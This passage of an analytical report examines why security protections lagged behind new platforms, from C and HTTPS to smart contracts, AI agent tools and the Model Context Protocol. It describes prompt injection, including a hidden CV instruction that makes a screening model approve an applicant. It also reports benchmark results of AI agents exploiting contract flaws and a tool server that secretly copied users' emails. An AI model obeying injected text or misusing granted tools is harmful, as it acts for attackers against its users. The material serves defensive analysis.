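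These designs remove some kinds of fault but not others. In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, even though security firms had audited the exchange. Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication gives too large a number, but not when shifting binary digits to the left pushes some off the end. Cetus used a library with its own check for this, but the check was wrong, so the attacker could pay a single token for an enormous share of the exchange's funds.

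It is hard to say whether contracts on these platforms are safer overall, because they hold much less money and so attract fewer thieves. By the usual public estimates, financial contracts on Ethereum held roughly 30 times as much money in mid-2025 as those on Sui and several hundred times as much as those on Tezos. In Chaliasos and colleagues' survey, 25 of 27 developers and all 22 auditors worked on Ethereum.

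Ethereum's early start explains much of this. A new lending contract is more useful where it can work with existing exchanges and currencies, and those were on Ethereum. Several competing blockchains copied Ethereum's virtual machine so that existing contracts would run on them unchanged, but this also carried over Solidity's weaknesses. Ethereum was three years old when Tezos opened, so a technology can become hard to replace within a few years.

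### Losses in 2025 and 2026

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports that thieves took $8.74 billion in digital currency in 2026 up to early November, compared with $2.51 billion in all of 2025. These totals cover much more than faulty contracts. The security company PeckShield counted $8.6 billion in losses up to 31 October, of which about $6.3 billion came from a single theft from the exchange Binance (InternetUA, *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд*, 2026). The other $2.3 billion is close to the total for 2025, but that total also includes an unusually large theft. Attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by altering the screen on which its staff approved a transfer.

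Most of the money is now lost in ways that no contract analyser could prevent. The security company CertiK recorded losses of $268.2 million in November 2026. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) attributes 77% of that to breaches of wallets, which hold the secret keys that authorise payments. *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (Whale Alert, 2026) describes a similar shift within DeFi, from contract bugs to stolen keys, deception of staff and failures in the links between blockchains.

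Better audits may have pushed thieves toward easier targets. But a few very large thefts dominate these figures, so the share due to contract flaws can fall without contracts becoming safer.

### AI models as auditors and thieves

AI models can read a contract and guess what its author intended, which the older analysers could not do. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites one system that found 47.55% of the complex logic errors in a set of contracts from auditing contests, where traditional tools found none. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic errors in software, and the simplest methods worked best.

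Four groups have tested how well AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in contracts. The table gives the best result for each task, which often came from different models:

| Test | Flaws | Found | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, late 2025 | 34 that thieves used after the models' training data ended | Not tested | 56% | Not tested |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | About 120, mostly from auditing contests | 46% | 71% | 42% |
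| Peng, Wu and Zhou, March 2026 | 22 that thieves used after the models' release | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 541 past thefts, with fewer for exploits and repairs | 37.5% | 43.7% | About 23% |

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm created the EVMbench benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71% of the flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about half a year earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the scores for finding and repairing flaws.

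OpenZeppelin objected that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports during training. It also examined some of the newest entries and concluded that at least four of the supposed flaws could not be exploited. One depended on arithmetic wrapping around, which Solidity 0.8 prevents.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided the first problem by using thefts that happened after the models' release. Their agents found up to 65% of the flaws, but none completed a profitable attack in 110 attempts. Xiao and colleagues also used recent thefts, yet their agents succeeded on more than half of them. Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency and, in their main test, eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the necessary tokens themselves. Huang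 and colleagues told their agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had before asking for an exploit. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so all the scores are probably out of date.

The scores for finding flaws do not penalize the agent for false alarms. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra report is a mistake or a real flaw that the human auditors missed. An agent that reported every function as faulty could score well but be useless to an auditor.

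Repairing a contract looks harder than attacking it. Huang and colleagues accepted a repair only if it stopped the original theft and still let earlier legitimate transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the theft in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% also kept the contract working for its users. Most owners could not have installed a repair anyway, because only 153 of the 541 contracts used a proxy, which forwards each call to a second contract that the owners can replace. A proxy also lets a thief who steals the owners' key replace the code.

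Xiao and colleagues also looked for unknown flaws. In October 2025 they ran two models on 2,849 recently published contracts, in a simulation so that nobody lost money. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so a thief would barely have made a profit at the time. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a customer's reward also credited the reward to whoever called the function. The developers did not answer a warning, and an independent hacker eventually rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The other contract let anyone collect certain fees by naming themselves as the recipient. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact its developer, and four days after the AI agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

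## Why protection came late: testing the explanations

The table compares the five histories and includes more than one tool where listing only one would be misleading. Each lag is the difference between two calendar years, so some differ slightly from the rounded figures in earlier sections. "So far" means the lag had not ended by 2026.

| History and tool | Paradigm | First tool | General protection | Invention lag | Adoption lag | Protection lag | What other dates would change |
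|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | C, 1973 | Lint, 1978 | At Google by 2018 | 5 | At least 40 | At least 45 | Invention lag is 0 if C arrived with its 1978 book |
| Memory safety: bounds checks | C, 1973 | Burroughs B5000, 1961 | None for C | −12 | 65 so far | 53 so far | Invention lag is −10 counting from Hoare's compiler |
| Memory safety: canaries | C, 1973 | StackGuard, 1997 | Windows XP SP2, 2004 | 24 | 7 | 31 | Invention and protection lags are 5 years shorter counting from 1978 |
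| Sandboxing: Java applets | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, but attackers kept breaking the sandbox |
| Sandboxing: browsers | Mosaic, 1993 | Software fault isolation, 1993 | Chrome, 2008 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Invention lag is 13 and adoption lag 2 if the tool had to run on Intel processors |
| Web security: HTTPS | Web, 1991 | About 1994 | 2017 | 3 | 23 | 26 | Adoption lag is 26 if protection means 95% of page loads |
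| Web security: parameterized queries | Web, 1991 | 1980s | Usually optional | Negative | At least 37 so far | 35 so far | Invention lag is 13 for PHP with MySQL |
| Smart contracts: analysers | Ethereum, 2015 | Oyente, 2016 | Leading projects by 2023 | 1 | 7 | 8 | No date is known for ordinary projects |

In six of the eight rows, people took longer to adopt the tool than to invent it. The main question is therefore why they left working tools unused. Five explanations are common, and each would leave a different pattern in the record.

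### Nobody knew about the danger

If ignorance were the main cause of the delay, tools would appear soon after the first serious attacks and spread quickly. Two cases partly fit this pattern. StackGuard came 13 months after the Phrack article on buffer overflows, and Oyente came four months after the theft from The DAO.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long new software goes before someone publicly reports a flaw that attackers can exploit. Users normally find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, because the easy ones turn up first. To see whether security flaws follow the same pattern, the researchers studied 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including Windows and Firefox. For each release, they divided the time from release to the first reported flaw by the time from the first flaw to the second. A first flaw after 110 days and a second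 71 days later give a ratio of about 1.5. They called any ratio above 1 a "honeymoon".

Clark and colleagues found a honeymoon, meaning that the first flaw took longer to find than the second, in 431 releases (62%). The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. In 77% of cases the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so people had overlooked it for at least one whole version. Honeymoons were shorter when the first flaw was in old code. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to learn a system and that reused code shortens that time. Once someone finds one flaw, the same method may reveal others, or the news may attract more attackers.

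The effect is modest. If flaws turned up at random at a steady rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases, compared with the 62% observed. The yearly figures range from 49% to 71%. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. Counting those flaws from the release date reduced the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which means no honeymoon effect.

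A honeymoon of 110 days can't explain a lag of 15 years, but a whole method of attack can have a much longer honeymoon. Eight years passed between the Morris worm and the Phrack article, and about ten between the first description of SQL injection and its wide use by criminals. During such a quiet period, a builder may easily mistake a lack of attacks for safety.

Some of the ignorance was also avoidable. In 1974 Karger and Schell complained that when testers broke into a computer, its managers were reluctant to let anyone publish the details, so few reports reached the public. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read in their report about the idea of a hidden entrance in a compiler and built one. By 1984 he could credit the idea only to an "unknown Air Force document".

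Ignorance explains little of the adoption lag. Netscape understood the danger of eavesdropping well enough to build HTTPS in about 1994, yet most websites did not use it for two decades.

### Tools needed years to mature

If immature tools were the main cause of the delay, early versions would have worked badly and adoption would have followed once they improved. Control-flow integrity fits this pattern, since the first version was slow and Windows got a less strict one nine years later. Virtual machines for containers also fit, since they took too long to start until Firecracker. But Hoare's customers had dependable bounds checks in 1963, and an intern wrote the StackGuard prototype in a few days.

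Good practice can spread slowly even when it needs no new technology. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, listed ten lessons for software projects from a paper published in 1961, such as writing requirements that someone can test and programming defensively against users' mistakes. He compared them with 50 term papers in which his students described recent projects around Los Angeles. The projects had followed the lessons only about half the time, and one had saved money by dropping several proposed error checks. The term papers are anecdotes from one region, but they suggest that 18 years had not been enough for the advice to be followed consistently.

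Boehm blamed the delay partly on the field's rapid growth, because each year's newcomers had to relearn lessons that universities seldom taught. Companies also admired programmers who rescued projects in a crisis, although those programmers had often caused the crisis by never writing anything down. At TRW, Boehm's own company, developers most readily adopted methods that had already worked on a similar project, preferably with experienced users on hand to help. If adoption depends on that kind of experience, a tool can be technically finished for years before it is ready to spread.

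The kind of work a tool requires may matter more than its age. Erlingsson (2016), in *Data-driven Software Security*, argues that the main ideas of computer security date from before 1980, and that practical security has improved surprisingly little since. The exceptions are defences such as canaries, which nearly everyone now uses. These use the program itself to determine what to protect. Other defences need someone to write a policy, a list of what the program may do. The Solitaire game in Windows, for example, never uses the network, so a policy could safely block its access, but someone would have to write that policy and a similar one for every other program.

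This explanation fits the histories well. Java's Security Manager and Content Security Policy both required detailed lists of what to allow, and few people wrote good ones. Smart contract programmers face the same problem when they have to write a rule for a fuzzer to test.

### Sellers gained from shipping early

A software company decides when to release its product, but its customers suffer much of the damage from flaws. *Information Security and Externalities* (Schneier, 2007) explains that companies compare the cost of making software safer, such as extra developers and a later release, with what unsafe software costs the company itself. They leave out what their customers spend on security. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

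Let *L* be the expected loss to everyone that a delay would prevent, *s* the seller's share of that loss, and *C* what the delay would cost the seller. A seller who cares only about profit delays the release only if

*s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a new product has a flaw with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so *L* is $100 million. The company could remove the flaw by waiting six months. The table gives its decision for two costs of delay:

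| Seller's share of the loss | Loss the seller avoids by waiting | If waiting costs $20 million | If waiting costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | Ships now | Ships now |
| 30% | $30 million | Waits | Ships now |
| 70% | $70 million | Waits | Waits |

If the company pays for 5% of the damage, it ships, even though waiting would prevent damage worth five times what the delay costs the company. A law that made it pay for 30% would make it wait. But if a rival might capture the market during the six-month delay, the cost of waiting could rise to $60 million, and the company would ship despite the law.

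*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) explains why adding security early often puts a software company at a disadvantage. A product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and switching later is expensive, so one company tends to win most of the market. Anderson argues that it is therefore rational in many markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company building a platform also needs other developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT, for example, had access controls, but most programs ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

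*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that platform companies often neglect security while they are growing, then add too much once they dominate, to lock customers in. Windows XP Service Pack 2 fits the first part of this account, but Chrome does not, because Google gave the browser a strong sandbox before it had any users.

Customers could reward a careful company by paying more, but they usually can't tell which software is safe. Anderson compares this to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell. Only bad cars are left for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

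Cash machines provide some evidence that liability matters. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, but liability seems to affect how carefully a company spends on security as well as how much.

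Liability can also make a company wait when waiting does more harm than good. If the six-month delay would deprive customers of $90 million in benefits and cost the company $20 million, the total cost of $110 million would exceed the damage prevented. A company liable for 30% of that damage would still wait, because it wouldn't bear its customers' lost benefits. Anderson and Moore also doubt that Microsoft could buy insurance against such liability, because one flaw can harm nearly all its customers at once.

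Incentives explain well why HTTPS came late, since visitors bore most of the harm when a website lacked it. They explain the delay in protecting C programs poorly, because Ritchie's group was not racing a competitor to market. The volunteers who worked on Linux also had little to gain from early sales, yet Microsoft got stack canaries into general use before they did.

### Existing systems were hard to change

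If old systems were the main obstacle to protection, new platforms would have it from the start, and the tools that spread on old platforms would be those that required no changes to existing programs. Sandboxing and the defences for C fit this prediction closely. Smart contracts fit only partly, because Ethereum had no old contracts to preserve in 2015, but its designers still allowed reentrancy. The explanation therefore accounts for slow retrofits better than for missing protection in a new system.

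Bucknall and colleagues cite IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, as a case from outside security. Engineers standardised it in 1998, but it still reaches only about half of internet users. Because it isn't compatible with the old version, early adopters had to pay to run both. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that people get used to the price of an insecure product and then refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price at the start.

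Some protections also do little for their first adopters. Anderson and Moore give DNSSEC as an example and contrast it with SSH, which encrypts connections to remote computers, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic across a network. A company could protect its own machines with SSH or IPsec without waiting for anyone else, and both spread widely.

Multics shows how a default can prevent the problem. Its makers included new security controls in every customer's standard product, so developers had to make their programs work with those controls. Karger and Schell say other manufacturers sold such controls as an option, and many developers never learned the controls existed.

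### Protection slowed programs down

If lost speed were the main obstacle, the protections that slow programs least would spread fastest. The defences for C roughly follow this pattern, but HTTPS does not. Websites were slow to adopt it even though encryption barely slowed modern computers.

Developers may also overestimate how much customers mind the slowdown that protection causes. In 1984 IBM's security add-on for mainframes received a lower government rating than expected. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that discussion centred on one missing feature, which would have kept data from a deleted file out of a new one. IBM's engineers thought the feature would slow the computer too much. A competing product included it and got the higher rating at about the same time. Elliott's customers had also refused to give up their bounds checks for speed.

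### Three matched pairs

Each of these explanations fits some cases, so counting them won't separate structural from contingent lag. It is more useful to compare two situations that were alike in most ways but had different results.

Algol and C both ran on computers with little memory, but Hoare's Algol compiler checked every array access, while C discarded the array's length. Karger and Schell note that Burroughs had already written the B5000's operating system in Algol. A language with checked arrays could therefore be used for an operating system, at least on a machine whose hardware did the checking. This weakens the usual excuse for C, that Unix's developers needed it for an operating system, which had to be fast. The PDP-11 had no hardware for checking arrays, which largely explains the missing checks of 1973, but discarding array lengths was more of a choice.

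The same goes for hardware. Karger and Schell point out that the main family of PC processors could mark whole segments of memory as non-executable, but operating systems had hardly used this feature, except for a few designed for security. A more convenient version came much later, but some of the delay before 2004 was a choice.

The iPhone had sandboxed apps from the day its store opened, while Windows got them 27 years after its first release. The difference between Apple and Microsoft doesn't fully explain this gap, because Apple was also slow to restrict programs on the Mac. The delay on Windows was partly structural at first, because the processors that ran its first version could not keep programs out of one another's memory. It became largely structural once millions of people depended on old Windows programs.

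HTTPS before and after free certificates is the closest match of the three, since the websites and the basic technology were the same. After free certificates arrived, encrypted pages grew from a minority of Chrome's page loads to nearly all of them in about five years. If a free, automatic certificate authority had opened in 2000 and websites had switched at the same pace, encryption would have become normal around 2005, about 15 years earlier than it did. That is probably too optimistic, because encryption put more strain on the servers of 2000 and browser makers were not yet pressing websites to switch. Even so, a delay that free certificates could have shortened this much was mostly contingent.

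### Whether earlier protection would have been worth the cost

The case for accepting some delay in protection is that a useful technology can fail while its designers perfect it. Unix spread on cheap computers while Multics was late and expensive. In the 1980s governments and large manufacturers backed OSI, a set of networking standards meant to replace the internet's own. Bucknall and colleagues describe how OSI's committees tried to specify everything before anyone had built it, and produced standards too complex to implement easily. By the early 1990s many of the committees were organising their work by email over the internet protocols they hoped to replace. OSI lost because of its complexity, not because of security, but a long list of security requirements could have the same effect.

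Some early internet users also thought security would do harm. Bucknall and colleagues quote an argument that scholars should not need "walls as high as the sky", because these would obstruct the free exchange of information. If every website had needed a certificate costing hundreds of dollars in 1995, many of the amateurs who made the early web useful would have stayed away. They would have missed years of benefits for the sake of preventing attacks that were still rare.

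However, several of the missing protections would have taken little effort, such as the length check in su and automatic certificates. Delay also made protection harder to add, because each year of growth added more programs that a new defence had to accommodate. Officials sometimes stopped work that was going well. In August 1976 the US Air Force ended its computer security research, including a project to rebuild Multics around a small core that people could verify. Karger and Schell, who had a stake in that work, say it was succeeding and cheap by military standards.

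The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Much of the harm came from early designs that made protection hard to add later, and designers could have avoided some of that harm without delaying a release. C's designers, for example, could have kept array lengths. The web's designers would have found it harder to build in protection, because nobody had yet automated certificates.

### Secure systems that failed, and successes that nobody notices

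The five histories are a biased sample because they all concern technologies that succeeded and then became dangerous. People rarely write about a product that failed because its security cost too much.

The US government tried to create a market for such products. In 1983 its computer security centre published the Orange Book, which graded systems from D (the lowest) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (the highest). Lipner, who reviewed it before publication, says the expectation was that companies would start at C2 and then move up. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998 were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few people wanted it. IBM built a B2 operating system for PCs, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

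Price was one problem with the higher grades. Another was that they required controls that stopped users from moving secret information into less secret files. Commercial customers did not want these controls, and the US Navy's research laboratory found a secure message system of this kind almost unusable. The government's Fortezza card, which added strong encryption to ordinary computers, also failed. *NetTop 8 Years Later* attributes that failure to cost, inconvenience and poor compatibility with other systems.

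These failures don't prove that nobody wanted security. Karger and Schell report that manufacturers said customers would not pay for it, while customers said no major manufacturer had ever offered them the choice. Both could be telling the truth in a market where buyers can't judge security.

Successes are also easy to overlook, because no crisis draws attention to them. Java and Python have checked array bounds since their first releases, so buffer overflows in ordinary Java or Python programs never became a crisis that took a long campaign to end. Leaving out such cases makes the usual lag look longer than it is, and leaving out the unsold systems makes the drawbacks of early protection look smaller than they were. A fairer study would follow every platform launched in a given period, including the failures.

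## AI agents: permissions, untrusted text and tool protocols

AI agents resemble earlier computing technologies more closely than other AI systems do, because they open files, send messages and run programs on ordinary computers. Sandboxes and access controls therefore work on them much as they do on other software. But an attacker can steer an agent with an ordinary sentence, and nobody has found a complete defence against that.

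### How an agent acts

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as one that reads email. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program decides whether to run the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop, which repeats until the model writes a final answer.

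If a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails to go to a manager, the model writes two calls, one after the other:

```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=manager, message=summary)
```

The second call changes something outside the conversation, and such calls have become more common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 published tools by whether they read information, analyse it or act on the world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

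### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. If the model can also send email or move money, an attacker may be able to make it do those things too.

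Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched and about half a year before the first popular agents appeared. So ignorance of the danger can't explain why agents reached the public without a full defence.

Parameterized queries stop SQL injection by fixing a command's structure in advance, but a language model has no equivalent step. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the CV, but the markers are only more text in the same sequence. Developers can also train the model to give their instructions priority, as OpenAI began doing in 2024, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

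Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the problem to memory corruption in C. They report that for 22 months, until July 2024, one well-known phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models.

The right boundary between instructions and data is also harder to define. A user who tells an agent to do today's tasks from a to-do list wants it to follow instructions that it finds in data. If a colleague can add items to the list, whether the agent should follow them depends on what the user would want, and this can't be determined by using punctuation to mark where data begins and ends.

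A defence that works 99% of the time will probably fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers do better, because they can reuse whatever worked. Some developers argue that such a defence is good enough, since no security is perfect. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, replies that parameterized queries do work every time when programmers apply them correctly.

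David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. On that assumption, an agent that reads email from strangers should have only tools that the developer would give to a stranger.

### Separating decisions from untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns similar advice into a design rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. It argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so it recommends agents with narrower abilities.

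FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, follows this approach. It would handle the request about the three emails like this:

1. The program fetches the emails, labels them untrusted and stores them. The main model sees only a name for the stored text, such as `emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise `emails_0`. The program stores the summary as `summary_0` and labels it untrusted too.
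3. The main model calls `send_message` with `summary_0`, and the program fills in the text as it sends the message.

The main model chooses the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so a sentence hidden in an email can't redirect the message. The untrusted text only supplies a value, as in a parameterized query. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model leave it blank.

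Other requests are harder because the next step depends on what the emails say. For example, the main model needs information from untrusted text if it is to add a meeting to the calendar only when someone has asked for one. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting the second model to yes-or-no answers. An attacker might still cause a false yes, but could hardly fit a new instruction into it. The researchers left this feature out of their tests.

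If the main model reads untrusted text, rules limit what it can do next. The program checks the labels before each important call and may refuse a bank transfer, for instance, if the model has seen a stranger's email. The rules are ordinary code, so nothing an attacker writes to the model can change them.

Costa and colleagues tested these ideas with AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks and 36 goals that an attacker might pursue. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The percentages show how many tasks were completed when nobody was attacking, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

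| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Plain agent with rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES with rules stopped every attack but completed only about three-fifths as many tasks as the plain agent. By comparison, a slowdown of about 10% was usually enough to keep defences for C from being widely adopted. More than half of FIDES's loss in completed tasks came from hiding the text, which GPT-4o handled poorly. With o1, a better model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with rules rose from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones.

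The zero in the table also slightly overstates how well FIDES with rules performed. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues examined and judged harmless or wrongly scored. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the data that AgentDojo's attacks used. A real company has no list of the data attackers will use, so someone has to decide which data to trust and which tools need a rule, much as with Java's Security Manager and Content Security Policy.

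When a rule blocks an action, the program can ask the user whether to allow it instead of refusing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares agents that ask about every consequential action with agents that ask only when an action breaks a rule. Asking only about rule-breaking actions cut the number of questions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 with no loss of completed tasks. The test assumes that users recognise an attack when asked about it, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who get too many questions stop reading them.

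### Permission prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents, which write programs and run them on a developer's computer, have relied on permission prompts from the start. Auto-GPT, one of the first popular agents, appeared in March 2023 and asked before each action unless the user let it run continuously. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, asked before changing files or running most commands. Users could turn the prompts off with an option called `dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name suggests that Anthropic knew people would want to do this even though it was unwise.

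Sandboxes took about two years longer. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool had one when it came out in April 2025. In its most automatic mode on a Mac, commands could change files only in the project's folder and could not use the network. The next month, OpenAI released a version of Codex that ran on its own servers and gave each task a separate container, with no internet access while the agent worked. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and said it had reduced permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary because a command that can't leave the project's folder can do little harm elsewhere.

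By the end of 2025, permission prompts were normally on by default, but sandboxes were not. Codex and, on Macs, the code editor Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI usually did so only if the user turned the sandbox on.

Two years is short compared with the 15 years that browsers went without a strong sandbox. Much of the work was already done, since Codex on the Mac used a sandbox that Apple had built into macOS years before. Developers still have reason to loosen these limits because many programming tasks involve downloading code from the internet. And a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission the user has given it, such as sending email, just as it didn't stop Android apps from sending expensive text messages.

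### The Model Context Protocol

Agents also use tools that other people have written. At first, developers had to connect each agent to each service separately. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format for these connections. A small program called an MCP server, running on the user's computer or reached over the internet, provides tools to any agent that uses the format.

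OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main toolkits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts, or connected computers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster MCP spread, because early hosts were expensive machines shared by many people, while a programmer can write an MCP server in an afternoon. Many of the 70,000 may also have few or no users.

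The rules about who may use a remote server have changed several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, with no required check on who is connecting |
| March 2025 | Optional authorization, based on the existing standard OAuth |
| November 2025 | A new way for agents to identify themselves, with the old way kept for compatibility |
| July 2026 | Old way formally marked for removal, but still working |

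OAuth lets people give one program limited access to their account with another service without handing over a password. Its current main version dates from 2012, 12 years before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched without it. MCP's March 2025 rules, in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), made authorization optional and described how developers could provide it if they chose to. However, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory from March 2025.

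Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet, of which 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations containing nothing sensitive, but one that a company had meant to keep internal exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

The servers that did use OAuth often had trouble with registration. Normally, a developer registers a program with a service in advance, so the service knows who is asking for access. There were too many agents and servers to register every combination by hand, so MCP's designers recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues against this because it creates large numbers of anonymous programs with no accountable person or company behind them. An attacker can also register a program this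 way, and a user tricked into approving it may give the attacker access to an account.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this kind of registration in 115 of the 119 servers they tested (96.6%). They tested only servers that supported it and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls, so the figure doesn't describe MCP servers in general. It does suggest that the method was too hard for most of the programmers using it, so more careful programming is unlikely to be the whole solution.

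With the replacement, a developer publishes a description of their program at a web address, and the server fetches it from there. This ties the program to a domain that somebody controls, much as Let's Encrypt ties a certificate to one. The replacement came only a year after MCP itself, but a server that accepts the old method is still exposed through it. The project's policy is to give developers at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature, so the old method will probably last until mid-2027 or later.

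### Who should make launching a server safe

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning in MCP's documentation that an MCP server on the user's own computer runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. The agent's program starts the server by running a command from a settings file, and MCP's official toolkits pass that command to the operating system without checking it.

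In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP's design. It explains that anyone who can change the settings can run any command, and that some products let outsiders change them through a web page. The company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial services this way. Their upper estimate is that 200,000 installations are vulnerable, but the company sells protection against the problem.

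According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic answered that this was not a valid vulnerability because users have to approve a change to the settings file. The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project likewise makes whoever installs the server responsible for isolating it, and warns that this way of launching one "is not a sandbox". OX Security's researchers replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the problem.

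Anthropic is right that the feature is meant to start programs, and a product that lets strangers choose the program has a flaw of its own. Its argument about approval also held for the coding tools OX Security examined, except Windsurf, where the researchers say an attack needed no action from the user. But `gets` stayed in C for a long time despite warnings, so there is little reason to expect that warnings will be enough here.

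One proposed fix would have let agents start only servers that came with a manifest, a file declaring what the server runs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published one. Existing servers were already an obstacle to changing MCP seventeen months after its release. A manifest also would not reveal whether a server's author was dishonest. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved properly through 15 versions before its author added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

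### Whether a security deficit is building up

Bucknall and colleagues fear that MCP will repeat the history of HTTPS and DNSSEC. If its designers put off security, they will build up a deficit that gets harder to remove with each new user. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for such a deficit exist, but they say plainly that they have not shown that MCP has one.

The registration method and the rejected manifests both fit their argument. The July 2026 release counts against it, because the maintainers were evidently still able to break old software. They removed the old method for opening sessions between agents and servers, and accepted that some existing programs would need rewriting. However, developers had asked for that change because it made large services easier to run. A security change that required similar rewriting but brought no visible benefit would be a better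 test.

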